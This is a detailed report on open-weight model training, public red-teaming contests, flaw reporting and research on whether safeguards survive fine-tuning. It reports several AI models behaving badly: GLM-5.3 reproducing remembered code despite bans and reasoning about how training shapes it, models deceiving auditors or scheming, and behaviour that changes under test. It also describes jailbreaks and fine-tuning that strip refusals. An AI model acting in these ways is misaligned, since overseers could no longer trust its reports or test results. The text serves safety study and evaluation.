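Some tasks don't need a judge. If a model has to add 17 and 25, a program can compare its answer with 42 and give a reward of 1 or 0. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Xu and colleagues used 349,300 prompts of this kind for Apertus:

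| Type of task | Prompts | How the program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100,000 | Compares it with the known solution |
| Following precise instructions | 80,000 | Tests each condition, such as a required format |
| Reasoning puzzles in 12 languages | 50,000 | Compares it with the known solution |
| Tasks with images | 50,000 | Compares it with the known solution |
| Programming | 37,200 | Runs the code and rewards it only if every test passes |
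| Tables, riddles and law exams | 32,100 | Compares it with the known solution |

The checks take almost no compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that writing the attempts takes most of the time and energy in Olmo's reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus made about a million attempts, and its scores were still improving when the run ended. A small consortium that relies on these checks because it can't afford raters can therefore still run short of processors.

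Automatic checking depends less on closed labs than the other methods that replaced human raters. A program can check whether a sum is correct regardless of which model produced it, and no terms of use apply to that program. However, people still had to write many of the original problems and exam questions, and the reasoning examples that prepare a model for this stage often come from other labs' models.

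Checks of this kind also avoid most disputes about values, but only because they leave out the questions people disagree about. A program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs but not that the model should have given it, and none of the task types in the table is about refusing a harmful request.

Training on checks alone can make a model worse at conversation. When Ettinger and colleagues rewarded Olmo 3 only for following precise instructions, it got better at that but worse at general conversation. Mixing in other tasks, including some judged by a language model, prevented the decline. After reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus gave terse answers, averaging 253 tokens. Preference training then nearly doubled their length and more than doubled the model's score on AlpacaEval, a conversation test judged by a language model.

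More post-training does not always make a model safer. Olmo 3.1's 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 92.1 on Ai2's safety tests after SFT, but 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. Apertus, by contrast, gained four to five points on safety during its preference stage. The two teams used different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### What remains of human feedback

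Apertus's text data for supervised fine-tuning still includes 7,028 examples from OpenAssistant volunteers' conversations, about one in 530 of the 3,707,851 total.

A few groups have continued to collect human preferences and publish them:

| Dataset | Size | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 208,584 messages in the final release | Unpaid volunteers |
| PRISM (2024) | 8,011 conversations, rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries | Paid |
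| NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 40,000 comparisons | Paid |

PRISM links each person's ratings to their background and stated opinions, which makes it especially useful for studying whose values a model learns. Xu and colleagues tried its prompts for their charter stage but got better results with safety prompts from the company Gretel. The charter stage used only prompts and took its feedback from Qwen, so this comparison did not test PRISM's human ratings.

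Fewer people influence the newer models, and they do so at a different point. For Apertus, people wrote the charter and the judge's scoring instructions, and adjusted the templates for the charter stage by hand after reading the results of earlier runs. A badly written instruction to a judge can affect millions of scores, whereas one careless contractor at OpenAI could affect only their own rankings. But an outsider can read a page of instructions much more easily than they can find out how 40 contractors made their judgements.

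### How much outsiders can check

In June 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues scored 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, such as code, weights, data and documentation. They found that few projects shared their instruction-tuning data, and at best half shared data from the reinforcement learning stage. Many had also inherited undocumented data from their base models. OpenAssistant and a tuned version of BigScience's BLOOM scored highest. None of the 15 yet had a peer-reviewed paper.

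The most open projects now disclose much more. Tülu 3, Olmo 3.1, SmolLM3 and Apertus 1.5 all come with their tuning data. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that in September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. But these models are exceptions, and they are promoted for their openness. Across all downloads from Hugging Face, the share of models with disclosed training data had fallen to 39% by 2025.

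The European Open Source AI Index, which continues the work of the 2023 survey, now uses 14 criteria. It assesses base-model data and tuning data separately, so good documentation of the first can't obscure a lack of disclosure about the second. The index records that the developers of EuroLLM-22B, an EU-funded model released in December 2025, published its supervised fine-tuning dataset and a description of its base data.

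The 2023 survey listed RLHF data separately, while the index combines all tuning data. Readers have to open a model's entry to find out whether "data" includes preferences. Neither version has a criterion for who or what made the judgements, which mattered less when people made nearly all of them.

Full records let outsiders repeat a model's training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of a small Olmo 2 model with Ai2's own scripts, and found from the public logs that Ai2 had summed the errors in each batch during SFT, while the rerun averaged them. A written summary of the method would probably have left out such a small setting, and nobody could have told whether it explained a difference in the results.

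Intermediate checkpoints help locate the training stage that caused a change. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training affects models' use of information they hold internally. The researchers could test Olmo and Apertus after each stage, but for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 they could compare only the base and finished models. A safety tester could use the same checkpoints to find whether a fault first appeared in the fine-tuning, preference or reinforcement learning stage.

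After a German consortium released Soofi S, outsiders found questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, in the published data, in both English and German. The consortium had included rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks and had intended to leave out the test questions. But GPQA's creators had stored the whole test under the label "train", and the consortium's software relied on that label, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

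The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, which looked like ordinary progress, so nobody on the team noticed the error. The consortium dropped the test, recalculated its comparisons and began checking all its training data against test questions. Outsiders with only the weights would at most have seen a suspiciously good score. The error affected a benchmark, not a dangerous ability, but a tester could search the training data for instructions on making weapons in the same way.

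The best records identify the judge model a team used, but even they rarely show what it would have cost to hire people instead, or whether anyone argued for doing so. Released checkpoints can't fill these gaps. Apertus's report is unusual in recording several rejected options along with their scores. Most projects describe only the method that worked, so readers can't tell how many safer or more representative options the team rejected for slightly higher mathematics scores.

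## Whether open release brings more testers, and whether their findings are used

Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data by searching for them. Publication makes such searches possible, but most published models attract very little attention. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined the records of 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads.

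The top 1% of models had 99% of all downloads, and the other models had the remaining 1%. The average model in the top group therefore had about 9,800 times (99 × 99) as many downloads as the average model outside it.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people test a model, because a company's servers may download it thousands of times while a researcher needs only one copy. But if nobody downloads a model, no outside testers have white-box access to it.

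The records suggest that too few people examine most open models to find all their faults. Supporters often cite the open-source software saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but 89% of contributors to models on the site had not collaborated with anyone else. According to earlier research summarised by Linåker and colleagues, users gather around a model at release and soon leave for newer ones. Those who stay mostly ask for documentation, support or wider access, and the developers who maintain models spend more effort on performance than on fixing faults.

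A little-used consortium model will probably get most of its outside scrutiny in the weeks after release, if it gets any. Models in smaller languages are likely to get even less, because few people in an already small audience can judge whether an answer in Norwegian or Thai is dangerous. Obscurity may also reduce misuse, but one person with a copy could still use the model to cause harm.

### The DEF CON tests of 2023 and 2024

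A project can recruit testers instead of waiting for them. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, the volunteer group AI Village and two other organisations held a public test of models from eight developers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants, which works out at about 74 messages each. Three of CarperAI's partners took part. Scale AI built the testing platform, and Hugging Face and Stability AI were among the eight developers.

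Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also took part, although they kept the parameters of their leading models private. A developer can therefore get thousands of public testers without an open release. However, as AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains, those testers competed to find single examples of bad behaviour, which don't show how often a model behaves badly.

For the 2024 conference, the organisers wanted full flaw reports, which document a model's failures for the people able to fix them. Fortune (2024) described the aim as a process like the one that has long given software companies time to fix a security bug before it becomes public. The targets were OLMo, an early member of Ai2's Olmo family, and WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and answers.

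*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 people produced 200 reports. Most used a website run by the startup Dreadnode to send prompts to OLMo and collect its answers. They then argued that the answers contradicted the model card, Ai2's statement of what OLMo was for and how well it should perform. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet. Participants submitted their reports through Bugcrowd, a service that companies use to pay people for finding security flaws, where they and the judges could also exchange messages.

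The judges came from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety organisation. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* told participants that the judges would act like a company deciding what to do about a reported flaw. They considered whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether the problem contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not make OLMo look worse by leaving out the times it behaved well.

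Most reports failed the first check, usually because they gave one instance of a weakness that Ai2 already knew about. The judges changed the payments to encourage broader evidence:

| Stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| After half a day | The main bounty rose tenfold to $500, for evidence that the card needed changing |
| Same time | A new $50 bounty rewarded a single prompt that produced a violation |
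| End of the first day | Jailbreaks no longer qualified for $50 and had to show a general failure |

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced the increase and the smaller bounty. Jailbreaks were later restricted because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer was frustrated by each rule that excluded his work, but he went on to earn $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 paid out. This included two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. After that bonus, the remaining money could have covered the main $500 bounty for at most 12 of the 200 reports.

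Ai2 used some of the findings. The model card could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice, and a participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes made it up. This was a real risk, since lawyers had already filed court papers containing cases invented by chatbots. Ai2 changed the card during the event to rule out that use, but the new wording helps only people who read it, and OLMo's behaviour stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues expected the jailbreak reports to help improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

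The judges also found a fault in their own setup. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it. This was more permissive than the judges had expected and made jailbreaks easier. Although OLMo is one of the most open models available, participants couldn't see this setting, and the website gave them no tools for working with the model's parameters. Most of them were therefore doing black-box testing, and Ai2 could have run much the same event with a closed model.

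### OpenAI's public test of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's 2025 challenge made more use of open weights. On 5 August the company released gpt-oss-20b and a larger model, and the same day it invited people to look for new vulnerabilities in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the prize fund was $500,000 and that gpt-oss-20b could run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model needed 80. Many more people could therefore test the smaller model on their own machines.

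Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with experiments that others could repeat. The contest drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre whose team did well. That is roughly one ranked entry for every ten participants, but several people could share an entry, so the figures don't give a precise completion rate.

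| Event | What people tested | Main form of access | Participants | Result | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Models from eight developers | Hosted platform | 2,244 | Over 165,000 messages | Not given |
| DEF CON 2024 | OLMo and WildGuard | Hosted website | 495 | 200 flaw reports | $7,400 paid from a $10,000 fund |
| OpenAI challenge, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Downloadable weights | Over 5,900 | Over 600 ranked entries | $500,000 fund |

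These numbers don't isolate the effect of openness. OpenAI is far better known than Ai2, its prize fund was 50 times as large, and people could enter its contest from home. A consortium that publishes a model without a contest can't expect similar numbers.

The timing also weakened the challenge as a safeguard. Testing began when anyone could already download gpt-oss-20b, so any flaws testers found were already in every copy in circulation. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the challenge as part of a shift in how the field evaluates models alongside rapid product releases.

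In October, prize-winners and other commended entrants presented their work at a workshop. One speaker singled out a project that examined the model's internal activity to explain why it sometimes broke its own rules. Durner reported in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the weakness also appeared in o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. An open model can therefore help people find faults in systems they can't inspect.

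Some results were unreliable at first. Durner later corrected one of his experiments, in which a comparison error had reversed the direction of a change. The OLMo judges had also received reports whose arguments didn't match the data. Having many testers therefore creates work for reviewers as well as useful findings. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what it changed after the contest.

### What testers can do with weights and data

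Someone who can only query a model sees a sample of its behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on audits that this sample is a weak basis for general conclusions, because a model can pass every test and still fail on inputs nobody tried. The sample also does little to explain a failure, which makes the failure harder to fix.

Access to a model's parameters helps testers partly because there are so many possible inputs. Changing one token in a 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, gives about five million possible prompts. A tester who can only query the model has to try each one separately. A tester with the parameters can calculate a gradient that roughly estimates the effect of all these changes at once, then test the ones that look most worrying. McGregor and colleagues list the lack of such tools among the limits of the OLMo event.

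White-box access also lets a tester look for information inside a model. While processing text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A tester can collect activations from labelled examples and train a small classifier on them, known as a probe. For two possible labels, it can take the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from the examples, b is a learned constant and p is the estimated probability of one of the labels. The dot means that the tester multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. If h is (2.0, −1.0), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −0.5, then w · h is 2.5, the sum is 2.0 and p is about 0.88. Real lists have thousands of numbers.

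The entry that Durner admired used such a classifier to distinguish the roles in a conversation. The results suggested that the model could represent a user's text as its own reasoning. Black-box testing could have revealed the resulting bad answers but not this possible cause. However, a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when it answers.

To test whether something inside a model affects its behaviour, researchers can change the activations directly:

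h′ = h + αv

Here v is usually the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of examples, and α sets the size of the change. Anthropic had used such changes to make a model less aware that someone was testing it. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Smith's AI-generated summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that the team also tried changes based on unrelated contrasts, such as where someone had placed a book. These changed just as much how often the model resorted to blackmail. Some of the effect researchers attributed to test awareness may therefore come from changing the model in any way. Open weights helped the institute check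 a developer's method as well as a model.

### A fault traced to the training text

In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's models could not repeat certain odd strings, several of them Reddit usernames. The models instead gave evasive replies, insults or an unrelated word.

The likely cause is that developers fix a model's vocabulary before they settle on its training text. They build the vocabulary from a sample of text, and a string that occurs often enough in the sample gets its own token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts mainly when the token appears. If the developers later filter out the pages that contained a username, its token stays in the vocabulary but its numbers remain close to their starting values, and the model behaves erratically when the token appears.

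A tester with only a chat window would have to find one of these strings by chance among some 50,000 tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins found them by examining the token representations in openly released models that shared OpenAI's vocabulary. But OpenAI had not published its training text, so they could only infer why the tokens malfunctioned.

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched many open-weight models for poorly trained tokens. They could identify likely cases from the models' weights, but needed the training data to confirm the cause. OLMo's training data was public, and their measure of undertraining was closely related to how often each token appeared in it.

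These faults mostly concern reliability rather than dangerous abilities. Research that traces faults in this way probably depends on a few well-documented models, such as Olmo and Apertus, from well-funded institutes.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how quickly outsiders will test an open-weight model when it is powerful enough. By the end of October at least four organisations had published results:

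| Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | The most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but about four months behind leading US systems |
| Anthropic | Developed working attacks on software weaknesses in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos |
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Sometimes considered how its actions in training might shape future models |
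| Irregular, a security company | Completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, and broke rules in other tests |

*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the cyber results from all three testers. Reuters had also identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or rule-breaking by agents running on Chinese models. Outsiders do test prominent open-weight models, but GLM-5.3 came from a leading company and drew attention for its abilities, so we can infer little from it about how many people would test a consortium's much weaker model.

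Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells closed models and restricts access to its strongest cyber systems. Its researchers also judged Z.ai's safeguards weak in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The government centre's separate assessment supports the claim about GLM-5.3's abilities, so that claim does not depend on Anthropic alone.

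Irregular tested the GLM-5.3 checkpoint that Z.ai officially released. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular's researchers hid vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered. This broke no rule in those tests, but it made the results a poor measure of the model's skill at finding new flaws. In other tests, Irregular explicitly banned reproducing code from memory, and the model repeatedly did it anyway. If Irregular had also had the training data, it could have checked which code the model had already seen instead of inferring it from transcripts.

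Apollo's study did not need the data or, judging by its account of the discovery, the weights. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reasoning that they noticed while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests and that nobody had tried to elicit. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote that a bad action now might become more likely later if training rewarded it, and took that into account when deciding what to do.

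Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A model with bad goals could behave well throughout training to keep them, then pursue them after release. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so the examples don't show it carrying out such a plan.

Access to the model's written reasoning mattered most. The developer of a closed model can choose whether to show this reasoning to outsiders, so the GLM-5.3 result is better evidence for making reasoning visible than for making weights downloadable. Open release did make the work easier to repeat, because other researchers can run the same model even if Z.ai dislikes the findings.

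Even so, Højmark and Newman argue that studying the finished model is not enough. Their best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. To check this, researchers would need to examine the model and its answers at several points in training. Z.ai released a finished model, whereas Ai2 publishes checkpoints and training logs for Olmo. A consortium that also published these could support the research Apollo wants more fully than one that released only the final weights.

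It is unclear whether Z.ai has used the outside findings. Reuters reported that the company delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing and did not immediately respond to questions about Irregular's report.

### Where a flaw report goes

Finding a flaw is of limited use if nobody who can fix it hears about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that the main reporting channels existed, and those who did were often unsure which one to use. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously.

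The forms also differ greatly:

| Reporting system | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's own | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's own | 5 | 9–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |

A short form is easier to complete but may leave out details a developer needs, such as the exact model version and how the person accessed it. Eight of the systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but by default recipients don't pass reports on. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several models usually has to contact each developer separately.

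It is especially hard to know where to report a flaw in a model built on other models. A serious flaw in StableVicuna, for example, might have come from CarperAI's tuning, from Vicuna or from Meta's base model, LLaMA, and might have affected every other model built on LLaMA. CarperAI's consortium had named no one to receive reports, so whoever found the flaw would have had to work out whom to tell.

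Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this burden. A person classifies the problem, fills in one form with six required fields and chooses who should receive the report. The software produces the report in a standard format that other systems can read, and can send it to several developers and databases at once. The team worked with MITRE, Hugging Face and CERT, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. This is reasonable evidence that people can use the form, but the form can't make developers act on the reports.

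Open projects already have less formal channels. Linåker and colleagues mention GitHub, Hugging Face's discussion pages, Discord, Reddit and mailing lists. Most of these work well for reporting an ordinary bug, but a public post about a dangerous flaw reaches people who want to exploit it as quickly as it reaches the developers.

Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model can tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. With open weights, uncorrected copies stay in use after a fix is released, so publishing the details helps attackers as well as warning honest users, however long the finder waits.

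Users tend to move on to newer models, which helps a little because fewer people will be running the flawed one after a year. But this doesn't fix derivative models that have inherited the fault. Their makers may not know about the correction, and some will have stopped maintaining them. The original developer could search Hugging Face for derivatives and warn their makers, but it can't find copies that people have altered privately.

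Once a project has wound down, as CarperAI's and OpenAssistant's have, there may be nobody left to correct its models. Flaws could still be reported to a public database, and Hugging Face could add a warning, but neither would fix the models. Before release, a consortium could avoid part of this problem by naming an institution to receive reports after the project ends.

### What closed developers can offer instead

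Closed developers can also give outsiders more than chat access, including the chance to test a model before release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests that Apollo Research ran before OpenAI released GPT-5. The model still deceived in some situations, for example by giving auditors false measurements, but did so less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. OpenAI had these findings in time to change the model before release.

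The two organisations have also worked on a remedy, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They measured how often models deliberately hid or distorted information relevant to a task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the improvement may partly reflect models detecting that they were being tested.

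Researchers could try the same training on an open-weight model, and nobody could stop them from publishing the result. But unlike OpenAI, they would have to persuade users to adopt the improved version.

A closed developer can also study a model before training ends, access that Højmark and Newman lacked for GLM-5.3. OpenAI has published examples from running Apollo's tests on a model late in reinforcement learning, with its reasoning visible. In some cases, the reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Outsiders invited by a closed developer could learn more about this than the public can from an open model's final weights.

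The weakness of such arrangements is that the developer chooses who takes part, what they can examine and often when they can publish. An outsider can't download an internal version of GPT-5 to repeat Apollo's tests.

Legal protection would help researchers who have no such invitation. McGregor and colleagues point out that security researchers and companies took decades to build a culture in which people can report software flaws without fear of prison. They want similar protection for people who independently test language models, even when the developer has no formal reporting programme. The developer of a closed model could also promise not to suspend the accounts of people who test it in good faith.

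The value of such promises depends on what they cover. Google's reward programme, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and redirects complaints about harmful content. If a developer protected only the research its programme accepts, someone who found a different kind of fault might still be at risk.

People who test an open-weight model on their own computer do not risk having an account suspended, but licences and criminal law still apply to them. Open weights make it easier to produce child sexual abuse material, and a tester may still commit a crime merely by keeping it as evidence for a report. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared offered guidance on such cases.

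A consortium can combine invited testing with open release. It could give selected outsiders its training checkpoints, fix the problems they find, and then publish the model for everyone else to examine. Hugging Face has lent an unfinished version of SmolLM to startups so they could test its abilities, and it could lend one to safety testers on similar terms.

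## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

Further training can remove the refusals that RLHF teaches a model, and Bengio and colleagues note that this is much easier when the weights are public. In 2022, CarperAI's partners presented RLHF as their main safety measure. Users would therefore be able to undo the safeguard the partners planned to release, and the people it was meant to stop would have the most reason to do so.

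In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is a fair description of refusals and of filters that users can switch off. It may be too pessimistic about models that never acquired dangerous knowledge, because an attacker would first have to teach it to them.

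### Filtering the training text

EleutherAI, which was supposed to train the 2022 model, later tested this idea with the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed potentially dangerous biology from a large collection of text and trained language models on the rest.

Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document for specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training documents, many of them harmless.

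Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. This took about 4% of the computation that the 2022 consortium would have needed for its 70-billion-parameter model.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also created a harder version that never shows the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

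The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but training on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

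The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But none of these models was strong for its size, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The defence fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A model with a search tool could presumably find such papers for itself. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the papers without the model, which limits how much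 help the model adds.)

Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. Other researchers who had filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If they are right, a consortium would still need RLHF or something like it to guard against most kinds of misuse.

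Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine. This measures how poorly the models learned during pre-training, not how long they would resist an attacker. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half and saw no substantial effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

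Casper and colleagues list further unsolved problems. In cybersecurity, the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps so much that a filter might remove both. Web text also comes in many languages, and a list of English terms for a virus won't catch a Finnish paper about it. This would be a particular difficulty for a project like OpenEuroLLM.

### A re-test of the filtered models

EleutherAI published its models, so outsiders could check the result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared the strictly filtered model with the unfiltered one and found that the advantage of filtering can disappear or reverse under different test conditions.

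They also explain why a model that lacks some knowledge at release may still learn it quickly. Their simplest example is a model with a single parameter, a. Its input x is always 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model's answer is a × x. At release a is 0, so the model always answers 0 and its answers contain no information about x. The loss is

loss = ½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is right every time. Language models are vastly more complicated, but the example is enough to rule out a general proof that missing knowledge means slow learning.

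The experiment is weaker than the argument. Rosati and colleagues ran three repetitions of 293 training updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained for up to 10,000 steps. On questions that the models had not trained on, the filtered model reached 54% in the changed conditions and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the gap may have remained, though three repetitions are too few to be sure. Rosati and colleagues dismiss the original result as an artefact in one passage, but their evidence better supports the weaker claim in their discussion, that filtering can't guarantee resistance by itself and may still be useful.

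*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold advantage of filtering without this qualification. It appeared two months before the re-test.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A consortium that starts from someone else's base model can't filter the text used to train it. It can only try to strengthen the model afterwards, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do so.

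*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known methods for making safeguards survive release. TAR trains a model to withstand simulated attacks, and the paper presented it as the first method to remain robust under its developers' rigorous red-teaming.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each kind. They scored the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has lost those abilities is of little use to a criminal.

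All 21 models ended up with a worst score above 0.74. TAR lowered one Llama model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but few developers would accept the damage it did to the model's general performance. The model's general test score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it, mostly because of wrong answers and partly because of answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A defence called Booster shows how easily a test can mislead. The researchers tuned it against a deliberately weak attack and then tried a strong one:

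| Qwen3-8B | Harm score after a weak attack | Harm score after a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| With Booster, tuned against the weak attack | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |

A developer who had tried only the weak attack would have reported a great success. If h(a) is the harm score after attack a, the relationship is

largest h(a) among attacks tried ≤ largest h(a) among all possible attacks

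These experiments can therefore disprove a claim of robustness with one successful attack, but they can't prove it, however many attacks fail. Failed attacks show only that the safeguards resisted what particular people thought of and had the budget to try. The experiments are still useful, because making attacks harder may deter some attackers, but the developer can't know how much effort someone will make three years from now.

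According to Casper and colleagues, research teams often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while other teams' re-tests show the best defences withstanding several hundred training steps. These figures are closer than they look because a step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But the *TamperBench* results suggest that the difference in units can't explain the whole gap.

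This is also a small field, and researchers often assess their own or their colleagues' work. Casper led the review of open problems, jointly led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and helped write *TamperBench*. *TamperBench* did not test filtering, and most of the models it did test were small, although early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

Some newer defences depend on restricting users' access to part of the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the developer protects a small set of safety-critical parameters, for example by encryption, while users can train the rest. It excludes attacks that bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that they would require far more resources than ordinary training. That may be true, but a determined attacker would still have good reason to try them. A consortium that adopted this approach would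 also no longer be releasing a fully open-weight model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If no safeguard is dependable, a developer can estimate how dangerous the model would be without any. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, then trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

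The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from security competitions.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests, but two of the Chinese models were released too late to be included.

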